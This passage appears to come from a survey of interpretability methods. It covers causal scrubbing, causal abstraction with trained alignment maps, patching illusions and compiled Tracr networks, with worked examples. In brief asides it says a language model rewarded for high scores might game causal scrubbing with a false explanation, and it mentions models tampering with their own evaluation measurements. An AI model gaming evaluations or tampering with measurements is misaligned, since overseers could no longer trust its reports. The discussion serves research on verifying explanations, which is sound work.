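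The faithfulness score doesn't test the names chosen for the groups of heads, since it would be the same if the groups had other names. Wang and colleagues say that they skipped some checks of the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and that the induction heads do a different job here from the one that gave them their name. The name "negative name mover" also turned out to be too narrow for head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues found that on ordinary text this head lowers the logit of any word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and".

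They tested that description by removing everything head 10.7 does except what the description covers, and 76.9% of the head's effect on GPT-2's output remained. Few published labels have been tested this way. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals in their IOI circuits and an LLM judge decide whether each description fitted. By that standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. They traced the circuits using only the network's attention weights, but the judge's verdicts can be wrong in all the ways that GPT-4's scores for neurons were.

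## Causal scrubbing of a network that checks parentheses

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also tests the descriptions of what each part of a network does, which a faithfulness score leaves out. Researchers state what information each part carries. A program then works out which activations should be interchangeable if the researchers are right, swaps them all at once, and measures how much worse the network does. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) wanted an equivalent of the automatic tests that programmers run on random inputs, so that checking an explanation would depend less on the researchers' own judgment.

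### Turning an explanation into swaps

A hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph of the network, in which nodes are computations and arrows show what feeds into what (researchers may group or split the network's parts as they like, provided the output stays the same on every input);
- a simpler graph that people can read, whose nodes compute plain facts about the input;
- a mapping from the nodes of the simple graph to nodes of the network.

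Any network node that the mapping leaves out is supposed to be irrelevant to the behaviour.

In the researchers' example, the network takes three numbers and predicts a label, true or false. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers and feed into D. The hypothesis is that A tests whether the first number exceeds 3, B tests whether the second does, and D takes the OR of the two. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter. If it is right, on the input (5, 6, 7) we can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. We can't do the same for B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't.

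The algorithm makes every such swap in one run:

1. Draw a reference input at random. Its label will be used to score the answer.
2. Start at the output. For each node feeding into it that the mapping covers, draw another input at random from those that give the matching simple node the same value.
3. For all the other nodes feeding into it, draw one input at random from the whole dataset and use their activations on that input.
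4. Move back to each node covered in step 2 and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into it, now matching the newly drawn input instead of the reference. Stop at the raw input.
5. Compute the network's output from this patchwork and record the loss against the reference label.
6. Repeat many times and average.

With invented draws, one run of the example might go like this:

| Part | Requirement for the draw | Input drawn |
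|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | (5, 6, 7), labelled true |
| D | First or second number above 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | First number above 3, to match (8, 0, 4) | (9, 1, 2) |
| B | Second number 3 or less, to match (8, 0, 4) | (2, 1, 9) |
| C | None | (1, 7, 3) |

A now gets 9 as its first number and random values for the other two, and B gets 1 as its second number. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs true. Suppose D actually tests whether the first two numbers add up to more than 6. Eventually the algorithm will draw a 4 for A and a 1 for B, which the hypothesis allows. The sum is then 5, the network outputs false, and the loss goes up.

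The researchers report the result as the share of the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

$L_{\text{network}}$ is the untouched network's loss, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when its answers are randomly reassigned to other inputs. In the parentheses study these were 0.0003 and 4.30, so a scrubbed loss of 0.30 gives

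$$\frac{4.30 - 0.30}{4.30 - 0.0003} \approx 93\%$$

The figure can be negative or exceed 100%. Chan and colleagues say it isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

### What the heads were supposed to do

The network is a transformer with three layers of two heads each. It classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced and outputs its answer at a start token placed before the first parenthesis. On randomly generated sequences, 26% of which are balanced, it is right 99.99% of the time.

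One way to do the task is to read from right to left. Let $p_i$ be the share of opening parentheses among those from position $i$ to the end. A sequence balances if it passes two tests:

- **Count test:** $p_1 = 0.5$, so there are as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Horizon test:** $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position, so no parenthesis opens without closing later.

The sequence `())(` passes the count test but fails the horizon test, because its last character gives $p_4 = 1$.

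The researchers had already analysed the network by other methods and thought it worked roughly as follows (heads are again labelled layer.head, counting from zero). Head 0.0 computes the share $p_i$ at every position, and the first two MLP layers turn the shares into passes and fails. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the start token, and head 2.1 does the same for the horizon test.

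They then scrubbed the network under increasingly detailed versions of this account.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only heads 1.0, 2.0 (count test) and 2.1 (horizon test) matter to the output | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first parenthesis is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds: 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0 at the first parenthesis | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
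| Instead adds: 2.1 reads a separate pass or fail at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a corrected version of $p_i$ | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Everything combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The first description of the three heads at the output recovered 88%, but the scrubbed network was much worse on balanced sequences (loss 1.31) than on unbalanced ones (0.25). A plot of head 2.0's output suggested that this was probably because the head pushed the answer towards "unbalanced" for sequences that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but began with a closing one. Adding the check on the first parenthesis halved the loss on balanced sequences to 0.65. The researchers point out that they could not have known from the 88% alone that the description was wrong. In random sequences, a slightly wrong feature usually agrees with the right one, so using it to choose the swaps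 does little damage.

**Where the count comes from.** Head 0.0 attends about equally to each position from its own to the end, and adds one vector, $h_{\text{open}}$, for opening parentheses and another, $h_{\text{close}}$, for closing ones. The two point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.995), so its output should be close to

$$p_i\,h_{\text{open}} + (1-p_i)\,h_{\text{close}} \approx (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

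This is zero when the counts of open and closing parentheses are equal, and its sign shows which kind is more common. The researchers split the head's real output into this prediction and a remainder, and let the algorithm swap the remainder between any two sequences. The loss hardly changed (0.53, against 0.55 without the formula), which is good evidence for the formula.

The evidence that head 0.0 matters on this route is weaker than it looks from the 88% score. When the researchers replaced head 0.0's output on this route with its output on a random sequence, the network still recovered 84%. So the claim about the head accounts for only four percentage points of the score, though the researchers regard the difference as significant.

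**The horizon test.** This was the weakest part of the account. The algorithm draws a separate sequence for each position that head 2.1 reads, and one false alarm among up to 40 of them is enough to make the network answer "unbalanced". The loss on balanced sequences rose to 3.61. The researchers traced some of the false alarms to head 0.0, which also attends a little to earlier positions. They replaced $p_i$ with

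$$p_{\text{adj}} = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_{\text{after}}$$

where $b$ is the attention the head pays to earlier positions, and the other two terms are the shares of opening parentheses before position $i$ and from it onwards. This version still gives the right answer for every sequence, and it raised the recovered loss from 77% to 84%.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the shorter version of the study, reports that the algorithm draws up to 51 different sequences for a single run when all the claims are combined. The combined loss of 1.22 is about the sum of the losses from the two detailed claims, 0.53 and 0.68. Small errors in an explanation therefore add up as it becomes more complete.

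### Is 72% a good score?

A program that ignores the parentheses and always gives a 26% chance of balance has a loss of

$$-(0.26\ln 0.26 + 0.74\ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

By the same formula, a program that uses only the frequency of balanced sequences would recover 87%, more than the 72% recovered by the full account of the network.

The reason is that the baseline, the network with its answers shuffled, does far worse than a cautious constant guess. The network is nearly always certain, so shuffling its answers makes about 39% of them confidently wrong, each with a loss of around 11. With the constant guess as the zero point, the best hypothesis in the table would drop from 93% to 48%, and the combined one from 72% to −113%.

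Redwood's researchers acknowledge the problem but reply that the scrubbed network is as overconfident as the original, and they expect that rescaling its outputs would put it well ahead of the constant guess. Accuracy partly supports them, since the network scrubbed under the combined hypothesis gets 82% right and always answering "unbalanced" gets 74%. They chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the network guesses as it does, and under that baseline a hypothesis that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs would score exactly zero.

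A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote in a comment under *Causal Scrubbing* that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. They would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but the scores they got could mean either that the explanation was mostly right with minor gaps or that it was too incomplete to be any use for safety.

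### Induction heads

The second study concerned a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Some heads in its second layer are induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", they raise the probability of "ley".

In the textbook account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, so the earlier "ley" carries the mark "comes after urs". The induction head at the new "urs" finds that mark and copies "ley". An attention head does this by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copying the values from the positions that match. In this account, the query and the values get their information directly from the tokens, and the keys get theirs from the first-layer head.

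Chan and colleagues first ran the induction heads on unrelated text, which raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on passages where induction tends to help. They scored each hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 increase that it recovered. Scrubbing only the values recovered 90%, only the keys 79%, and only the queries 51%. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%, for a loss of about 0.194.

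They then revised the account step by step:

| What the induction heads may use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The textbook account | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 62% |
| The last three tokens for matching, instead of one | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads exactly as they run | 91% |
| Three of those four as if they attended only to the current token, and the fourth by its average again | 86% |

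The researchers reached 91% by leaving four heads unexplained. They preferred the more specific account, which reached 86%. Adding a crude rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, mostly around quotation marks, raised that to 89%. They admit in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* that the final hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

This is probably the project's most useful result. The textbook account was widely accepted, and each of its three parts looked at least half right when tested alone. Testing the parts together showed that the account left out about two thirds of what the heads contribute.

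### False hypotheses that pass

In 2023 another group, using code that Redwood lent them, tried causal scrubbing on small hand-made computations whose workings they knew. One of these computations added four digits from left to right. The group tested all 24 hypotheses about the order of addition, and the method did well. The loss was zero for the true order and for the harmless variant that swaps the first two digits, and it grew as the hypothesised order became more wrong.

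But they also found false hypotheses that scored 100%. Here is a reduced version of one of their examples. A network should output $x + s$, where $s$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, but it has a fault and always outputs $x + s + 2$. Its error is therefore always 2. Take the false hypothesis that the network ignores $s$. Causal scrubbing then replaces $s$ at random:

| Real $s$ | Swapped-in $s$ | Error with $x = 10$ |
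|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 13 − 11 = 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 11 − 11 = 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 13 − 9 = 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 11 − 9 = 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the network uses $s$ every time. The swap changed the error in half the cases, but the increases and decreases cancelled out.

Cancellation of this kind requires a network that makes mistakes. Without the fault, the four errors would be 0, 2, 2 and 0, the average would rise from 0 to 1, and the hypothesis would fail. The parentheses network is almost perfect, so it has almost no mistakes of its own for swaps to repair, but swaps can still repair damage done by other swaps. When the researchers made the claim about head 2.1 more specific by drawing the parts of its input from different sequences, the recovered loss rose from 77% to 84%, although a stricter test should not be easier to pass.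 They concluded that mixing the parts had diluted the false alarms, and they didn't count the gain as legitimate.

Chan and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the hypothesis supplies knowledge that the network lacks. The task is to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that the network can't compute. A right answer earns 2 points in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, a wrong one loses 1 point in easy mode and 20 in hard mode, and "I don't know" always earns 0. The network guesses in easy mode, declines in hard mode, and averages 0.25 points.

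Another hypothesis is that in hard mode the network outputs the correct bit. On a hard question, causal scrubbing can swap in any input that gives the same bit under the hypothesis. Half the time this is an easy question on which the network happened to guess that bit, so the scrubbed network earns 10 points. Hard questions now average 5 points and easy ones 0.25, for an overall average of 2.6, about ten times what the real network earns. The score is so high because the simple graph contains the right answers, and those answers determine which inputs are swapped in.

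The researchers say that nobody working in good faith would propose this, but they also hoped to use the method on explanations from people or programs they had no reason to trust. A language model rewarded for high scores might well find such a trick, and its explanation would score well.

### Scoring the worst swap

Comparing the error on each input exposes the first kind of cancellation. In the table above, the error changes by 2 in half the cases, so the average size of the change is 1, even though the average error stays the same. Redwood preferred to compare averages because a network's behaviour is partly noise, which researchers would also have to explain if they compared individual inputs.

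Redwood's researchers have suggested instead scoring a hypothesis on the permitted swaps that increase the error most, since no permitted swap should increase the error if the hypothesis is true. In the example, the worst choice is to swap in +1 every time. The error is then 2 when $s$ is +1 and 4 when $s$ is −1, so the average is 3 and the hypothesis fails.

In Chan and colleagues' own version, one side proposes a hypothesis and an adversary may add details to it, which forbids some of the swaps. If an addition changes the score much, the original hypothesis had left out something important. This would catch the trick with the hash, but not the example with $s$, which can only be caught by choosing the individual swap. As long as the replacements within each permitted group are random, the new $s$ is on average the same as the old one, so the error stays at 2 however the adversary restricts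 the swaps.

The worst case is a harsh standard, though, and a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, because one rare exception counts as much as a basic mistake. Head 2.1 gives a false alarm for some permitted sequences, and an adversary who could pick those every time would probably drive the score for the horizon test close to zero, even though the description is roughly right. Finding the worst case also requires a search through the permitted swaps, and there are a great many when one run combines 51 sequences. Another problem is that each side of the contest may redraw the network's graph, and Chan and colleagues had no way to combine two hypotheses built on incompatible graphs.

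### Vague hypotheses

The hypothesis "this network outputs whether the sequence balances" recovers 100% of the loss because it permits only swaps between whole sequences with the same label, which can't change the average loss. But it doesn't explain how the network works. In general, a less specific hypothesis permits fewer swaps, so performance drops less.

The group that tested the method in 2023 gave an example of a hypothesis whose vagueness is easy to miss. A computation checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for two positive numbers. The hypothesis that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$ describes the result correctly and passes perfectly, because the two conditions always agree, but the computation never compares $x_0$ with $x_1$ directly. Likewise, the hypothesis "this part sorts the list" passes whichever sorting method the network uses. A hypothesis that spelled out the steps of the wrong method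 would fail.

The dataset also limits what causal scrubbing can test. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't show which one the network uses. And if a hypothesis is so detailed that no other text in the dataset matches, there is nothing to swap in. Redwood Research gives the example of a passage with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. The web probably contains only one such passage.

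The researcher decides how specific a hypothesis must be. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but they don't define "specific". They tentatively suggest limiting how far a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps, which would count against vague hypotheses. Calculating the loss takes no judgment, but someone still has to choose the dataset, how to draw the network's graph, the level of detail and what score is good enough. One account of the induction heads scored 91% and a more detailed one scored 86%, and the researchers had to decide for themselves which was better.

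### Use since 2022

Causal scrubbing doesn't seem to have been used on a large model. While working at Redwood, Variengien, who helped find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, used the method to test that circuit. The test scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit but no MLP layers. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, called the results mediocre in a later review under Redwood Research's post. A reply to the review lists successful uses, all on toy networks. In one, earlier findings about a network that does modular arithmetic held up well. Causal scrubbing was also used to check solutions to public interpretability puzzles.

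Shlegeris gives three reasons why few people built on the work:

- It is moderately annoying to implement.
- It makes explanations look bad, in his view because they are bad, so researchers have little incentive to use it.
- The field isn't very focused on checking whether its explanations are faithful, and Redwood didn't persuade many people that a low score means an explanation is seriously wrong.

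Running time is another obstacle, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output. If each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers had 10 important nodes, all connected, there would be $10^{12}$ paths. Redwood knew of this problem and tried several times to fix it.

Shlegeris writes that negative results such as these low scores were the project's main contribution, and that they led Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months later. He doubts that anyone has produced, or will produce, a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. He would judge methods that use a model's internals by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to assess it.

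One commenter who liked the method worried that it set too strict a standard for calling something a real circuit. The parentheses study partly supports this concern, because an account that seems right in outline scored worse than a constant guess once researchers combined its details. But if researchers relax the standard, they need another way to decide how much error is acceptable, and causal scrubbing doesn't provide one.

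## Swapping internal variables in trained and untrained networks

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be interchangeable and checks that the output stays the same. With causal abstraction, researchers make a bolder prediction by specifying how the output should change. They write down an algorithm with named variables and state where in the network each variable is located. The algorithm describes the network if swapping the activations at a variable's location changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable changes the algorithm's output.

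### One swap in a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes $(a+b)+c$, first finding $S=a+b$ and then adding $c$. A researcher thinks that a certain group of neurons holds $S$. To test this, the researcher uses activation patching, running the network on a base input, (2, 3, 4), with those neurons' activations from a source input, (6, 1, 5). In the algorithm, this swap changes $S$ from 5 to 7 and leaves $c$ at 4, so the answer should change from 9 to 11. If the neurons held something else, the answer would be different:

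| What the neurons hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| $b+c$ | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| $a$ | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The whole sum | 12 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

A single pair of inputs can fit more than one hypothesis. With (5, 1, 7) as the source, "the neurons hold $a+b$" and "the neurons hold $b+c$" both predict 10. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. This average can hide the fact that a hypothesis holds for some inputs and fails for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting the inputs into groups whose members can stand in for one another and training a classifier to predict where the hypothesis holds.

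### Training a map to find the variable

A variable can be spread across neurons that also encode other variables. Suppose an invented network's last layer has two neurons, $n_1=2S+c$ and $n_2=2S-c$, and its output is $0.75\,n_1-0.25\,n_2$, which equals $S+c$. The neurons are at 14 and 6 on the base input ($S=5$, $c=4$) and at 19 and 9 on the source input ($S=7$, $c=5$). Replacing the base's $S$ with the source's should therefore give an output of $7+4=11$. Swapping only the first neuron gives 12.75 and swapping only the second gives 8.25, so neither neuron alone holds $S$. But the sum $n_1+n_2=4S$ depends only on $S$, and the difference $n_1-n_2=2c$ depends only on $c$. If we take the sum from the source (28) and keep the difference from the base (8), the neurons become 18 and 10, and the output is 11, as predicted.

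The rule that turns neurons into such coordinates is an alignment map, $\phi$. It has to be reversible, because after the swap the network needs ordinary activations to continue from:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The subscripts mark the coordinates assigned to $S$ and the remaining coordinates. In a real network nobody knows the right map, so researchers train one. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), from Atticus Geiger and colleagues. It performs many swaps, compares the network's output with the algorithm's answer each time, and adjusts the map to reduce the error while keeping the network's weights fixed.

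The map is therefore a second model, trained to match the algorithm's answers. A high IIA may mean that the map has located $S$ in the network, or that the map has learned to produce the answers itself. DAS usually makes the second less likely by restricting the map to rotations of the activation space.

### Any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

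- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The researchers consider these conditions reasonable. They proved that transformers with random weights meet the second one, if we ignore rounding. Their proof, applied to the sum, is roughly as follows.

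1. Each input produces its own activation, so the activation identifies the input.
2. The map turns the activation into coordinates, each of which identifies the input by itself. A single real number is enough for this, because there are more real numbers than inputs. The coordinate labelled $S$ therefore determines $a+b$, even if the network never computed it.
3. A swap combines the $S$ coordinate from (6, 1, 5) with the other coordinates from (2, 3, 4). This combination never occurs in a normal run, so nothing yet determines which activation it should turn back into.
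4. Whoever builds the map can choose that activation, and chooses one that makes the network output 11. The third condition guarantees that there is one.
5. The same choice for every other combination brings the IIA to 100%.

The map does the addition that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Another map would fit $a+(b+c)$ to the same network just as well, by outputting an activation that leads to 8.

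This test compares the network's output with a sum, so a language model's mistaken judgment cannot affect the result. But a false hypothesis would get the same score as a true one, provided its algorithm gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. A perfect score is therefore not evidence that such a hypothesis is true.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, and Sutter and colleagues describe them as a form of extreme overfitting. They tested separately whether training would find one in practice.

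### Untrained networks that pass

Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons. It received four short vectors and had to determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. With rotations, the IIA dropped at the third layer for the two algorithms that compute these equalities as separate steps, as it did in Geiger's original study. With a flexible map, itself a reversible neural network, the IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so the results no longer suggested that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. On an untrained copy of the network, the most flexible map scored over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

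For a third algorithm, which only copies the first vector and does the rest in one step, the IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including the flexible one. The researchers attribute this to the flexible map's limited capacity. It was over 99% accurate when fitted to 1,000 training swaps, but at most 55% accurate with 1,280,000. So in practice, using a map of limited size and a lot of training data can still rule out some hypotheses.

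Another experiment used networks trained to follow one of two logically equivalent formulas, so the correct formula was known. At the layer where that formula had been planted, rotations gave it a perfect score and gave the other formula about 75% or 65%, depending on which one was planted. With flexible maps, the two formulas scored almost the same.

The language model experiment used the IOI task, in which a model must continue a sentence with the right one of two names, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. Only the two largest models had learned the task, but the flexible map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The largest model began to do the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly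 at every stage, including before training.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained network can't, so the map must have supplied the ability.

### Simpler maps, new inputs and random networks

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. On the IOI task, the rotations' score followed the model's own accuracy fairly closely and came near 100% only after full training. But this helps only if networks store variables linearly, and growing evidence suggests that some don't. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A rotation may miss a variable stored in a curved way, while a flexible map may find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to balance the two risks. They are inclined to trust the linear result on the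 IOI task but say they can't justify this formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they can learn part of the task.

A second remedy is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data. The main IOI experiment used new test sentences, but their names had also appeared in training. When the researchers tested with new names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and the rotation scored reasonably high. This is the best evidence that the test can be made to work, since testing with new names separated the trained model from the untrained one even with a flexible map. However, researchers have to choose what to hold out, and the first test set here did not expose the problem.

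The third remedy is to compare the trained network with a randomly initialised copy. The same control showed that labels for features of untrained transformers can score highly. Even if the trained network scores clearly higher, the map may be using something the network learned in training other than the hypothesised algorithm.

### Illusions in subspace patching

Researchers had noticed problems with linear maps before the theorem. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or a few directions, and DAS does this using a rotation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that subspace patching can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

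Their example is a network with three neurons that copies its input $x$ to the output. The first neuron holds $x$, the second is always 0, and the third holds $x$. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the first has no effect on it. The neurons are (1, 0, 1) when $x=1$ and (5, 0, 5) when $x=5$. Patching from the $x=5$ run into the $x=1$ run, along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, splits the difference of 4 in the first neuron between the two. This changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Swapping the third neuron would give the same output, though neither of the first two neurons affects the output in normal operation.

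Makelov and colleagues suggested checking for such illusions by removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, then patching again. If the effect shrinks a lot, the original result was probably an illusion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the third neuron, which everybody agrees is the right answer. Part of that direction also makes no difference to the output, because raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 cancel out. With that part trimmed, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the right answer would count as an illusion under this test. They argue more generally that real representations will usually overlap with directions that later layers ignore, and that this overlap comes from geometry and is not a fault.

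The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than it was. Wu and colleagues say that restoring its length to 1, as the original implementation does, would make the drop larger, but in this network it removes the drop and the output returns to 5. Their conclusion about the test still holds here, because at either length the test fails to single out the bad direction in the network meant to illustrate it. The suspicious mixture gives 2.6 with the shortened direction, which makes it look less suspect than the third neuron, and both give 5 at full length.

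Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from real models. In the IOI experiment on GPT-2, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layers had an IIA between 0 and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets the task right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues took this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original study had relied instead on how far a patch shifted the logit difference, which can change without changing which name the model prefers.

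### Part of a state with more effect than the whole

Swapping a learned direction often has more effect than it should. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared this with copying the entire activation from the source run, which requires no training. On film reviews, swapping a single direction that DAS learned in the last state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state.

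Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. If swapping one direction has an effect of 3 and swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, everything else must contribute about −2. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect, so it favours directions that the rest of the state would normally counteract. When they trained DAS to match the effect of swapping the whole state, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. IIA can hide the excess because it measures only whether the answer changed as predicted.

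Comparing a patch's effect with that of a whole swap doesn't require researchers to judge which directions the network ignores. The comparison catches inflated effects, but it would not catch the three-neuron illusion, where the two effects are equal.

### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (*Parasite Features*, 2026) found a more general form of the illusion, in which neither direction has to be disconnected. It requires one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output, but the network need not connect the two.

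The main example is carrying the one in two-digit addition. The base is 27 + 64 = 91, where the ones digits add up to 11 and carry. The source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry. If a map has found the carry, replacing its value in the base with its value from the source should turn 91 into 81.

A simplified version shows how a linear map can fake this. Let $g$ be 1 when a sum carries and −1 when it doesn't, and suppose nothing later in the network uses $g$. Let $t$ be an amount that later layers add to the answer, normally 0. Define new coordinates $z_1=g$ and $z_2=t-5g$, and swap only $z_1$. Converting back gives

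$$t' = z_2^{\text{base}} + 5\,z_1^{\text{source}} = t_{\text{base}} + 5\,(g_{\text{source}} - g_{\text{base}})$$

For the two sums above, $t'=0+5(-1-1)=-10$, so the answer falls from 91 to 81. If the base doesn't carry and the source does, the answer rises by 10, and if both carry, nothing changes. Every swap gives the predicted answer, but only the map links carrying to adding ten. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that such linear maps exist whenever the two directions separate cleanly enough. Under stricter conditions, rotations can do the same.

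Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of these additions right. Rotations alone had failed to locate the carry in this model, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates succeeded. To see why, the researchers moved activations to points all over that two-dimensional plane. One direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, and moving along the perpendicular direction shifted the answer by ten. When they removed both directions from the model, its accuracy was still 98.8%, compared with 99.12% ± 0.13 when they removed random pairs of directions.

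Removing these directions did slightly more damage than the random removals, and the researchers acknowledge that later layers can make up for a missing part. Still, a loss of only 0.3 points would be surprising if the model relied on these directions for carrying. The researchers also trained a map under which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, the separating direction and the steering direction lined up, as they should if the model uses the variable.

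This partly settles the earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues were right that a patch can create a causal link that the network lacks, and Wu and colleagues were right that overlap with ignored directions is a poor sign that a patch has done so. The remedies for flexible maps, held-out tests and comparison with a random network, don't help much here. The faked carry worked on held-out sums, and a random network would probably score low because it has no direction that adds ten to an answer.

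Barez and colleagues distinguish between swaps, which test whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation, which tests whether it is necessary. The two directions in Llama were sufficient to control the carry, but ablating them had little effect. Llama may still compute a carry and store it in a non-linear form that these maps would miss.

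## Networks built with a known answer inside

Claims about how Llama carries the one are hard to check because nobody knows how Llama adds. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a known mechanism into a network and checking whether a method finds it. Two tests described earlier did this on a small scale. One checked whether SAEs could recover synthetic features, and the other checked whether causal scrubbing could identify the true order of steps in hand-made computations. Other researchers have planted both circuits in whole transformers and hidden behaviours in large language models.

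### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose two kinds of instruction match the two kinds of layer in a transformer. Elementwise instructions change the value at each position independently, as an MLP layer does. Select-aggregate instructions choose which positions each position should look at and average their values, as an attention head does.

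Their main example reports, at every character of a text, what fraction of the characters so far are x's. The program marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0. For each position, it then averages the marks up to and including that position. With $m_j$ as the mark at position $j$, the answer at position $i$ is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} m_j$$

On the text "xacx" the values are:

| | x | a | c | x |
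|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Compiling takes six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph whose nodes are the characters, their positions and the instructions.
2. List every value that each node could take. The list is finite because the alphabet and the length of the text are limited.
3. Translate each instruction separately, using a library of hand-made parts. Marking the x's becomes an MLP layer that works as a lookup table, and the averaging becomes one attention head.
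4. Assign the parts to layers so that each comes after whatever it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the vectors that pass through the network, and let nothing else use them.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

Each vector in the finished network has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A transformer alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the first attention layer and the last MLP layer in this network do nothing. The first MLP layer writes the marks, and the second attention layer averages them and writes the fractions.

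Any finding that the first attention layer plays a role is therefore wrong, however plausible the explanation sounds. But the right answer can depend on the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny transformer that does the same calculation.

Compiled networks are a poor place to develop methods. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero and that no two variables share a direction. Someone could find the working parts of such a network by listing its nonzero weights, but that approach would be useless on a trained network. Researchers who tuned a circuit-finding method on compiled networks might end up with one that relies on these zeros. On the running-fraction task, the weights of one compiled layer had a divergence of 6.87 from those of an ordinarily trained network, where 0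 would mean identical distributions.

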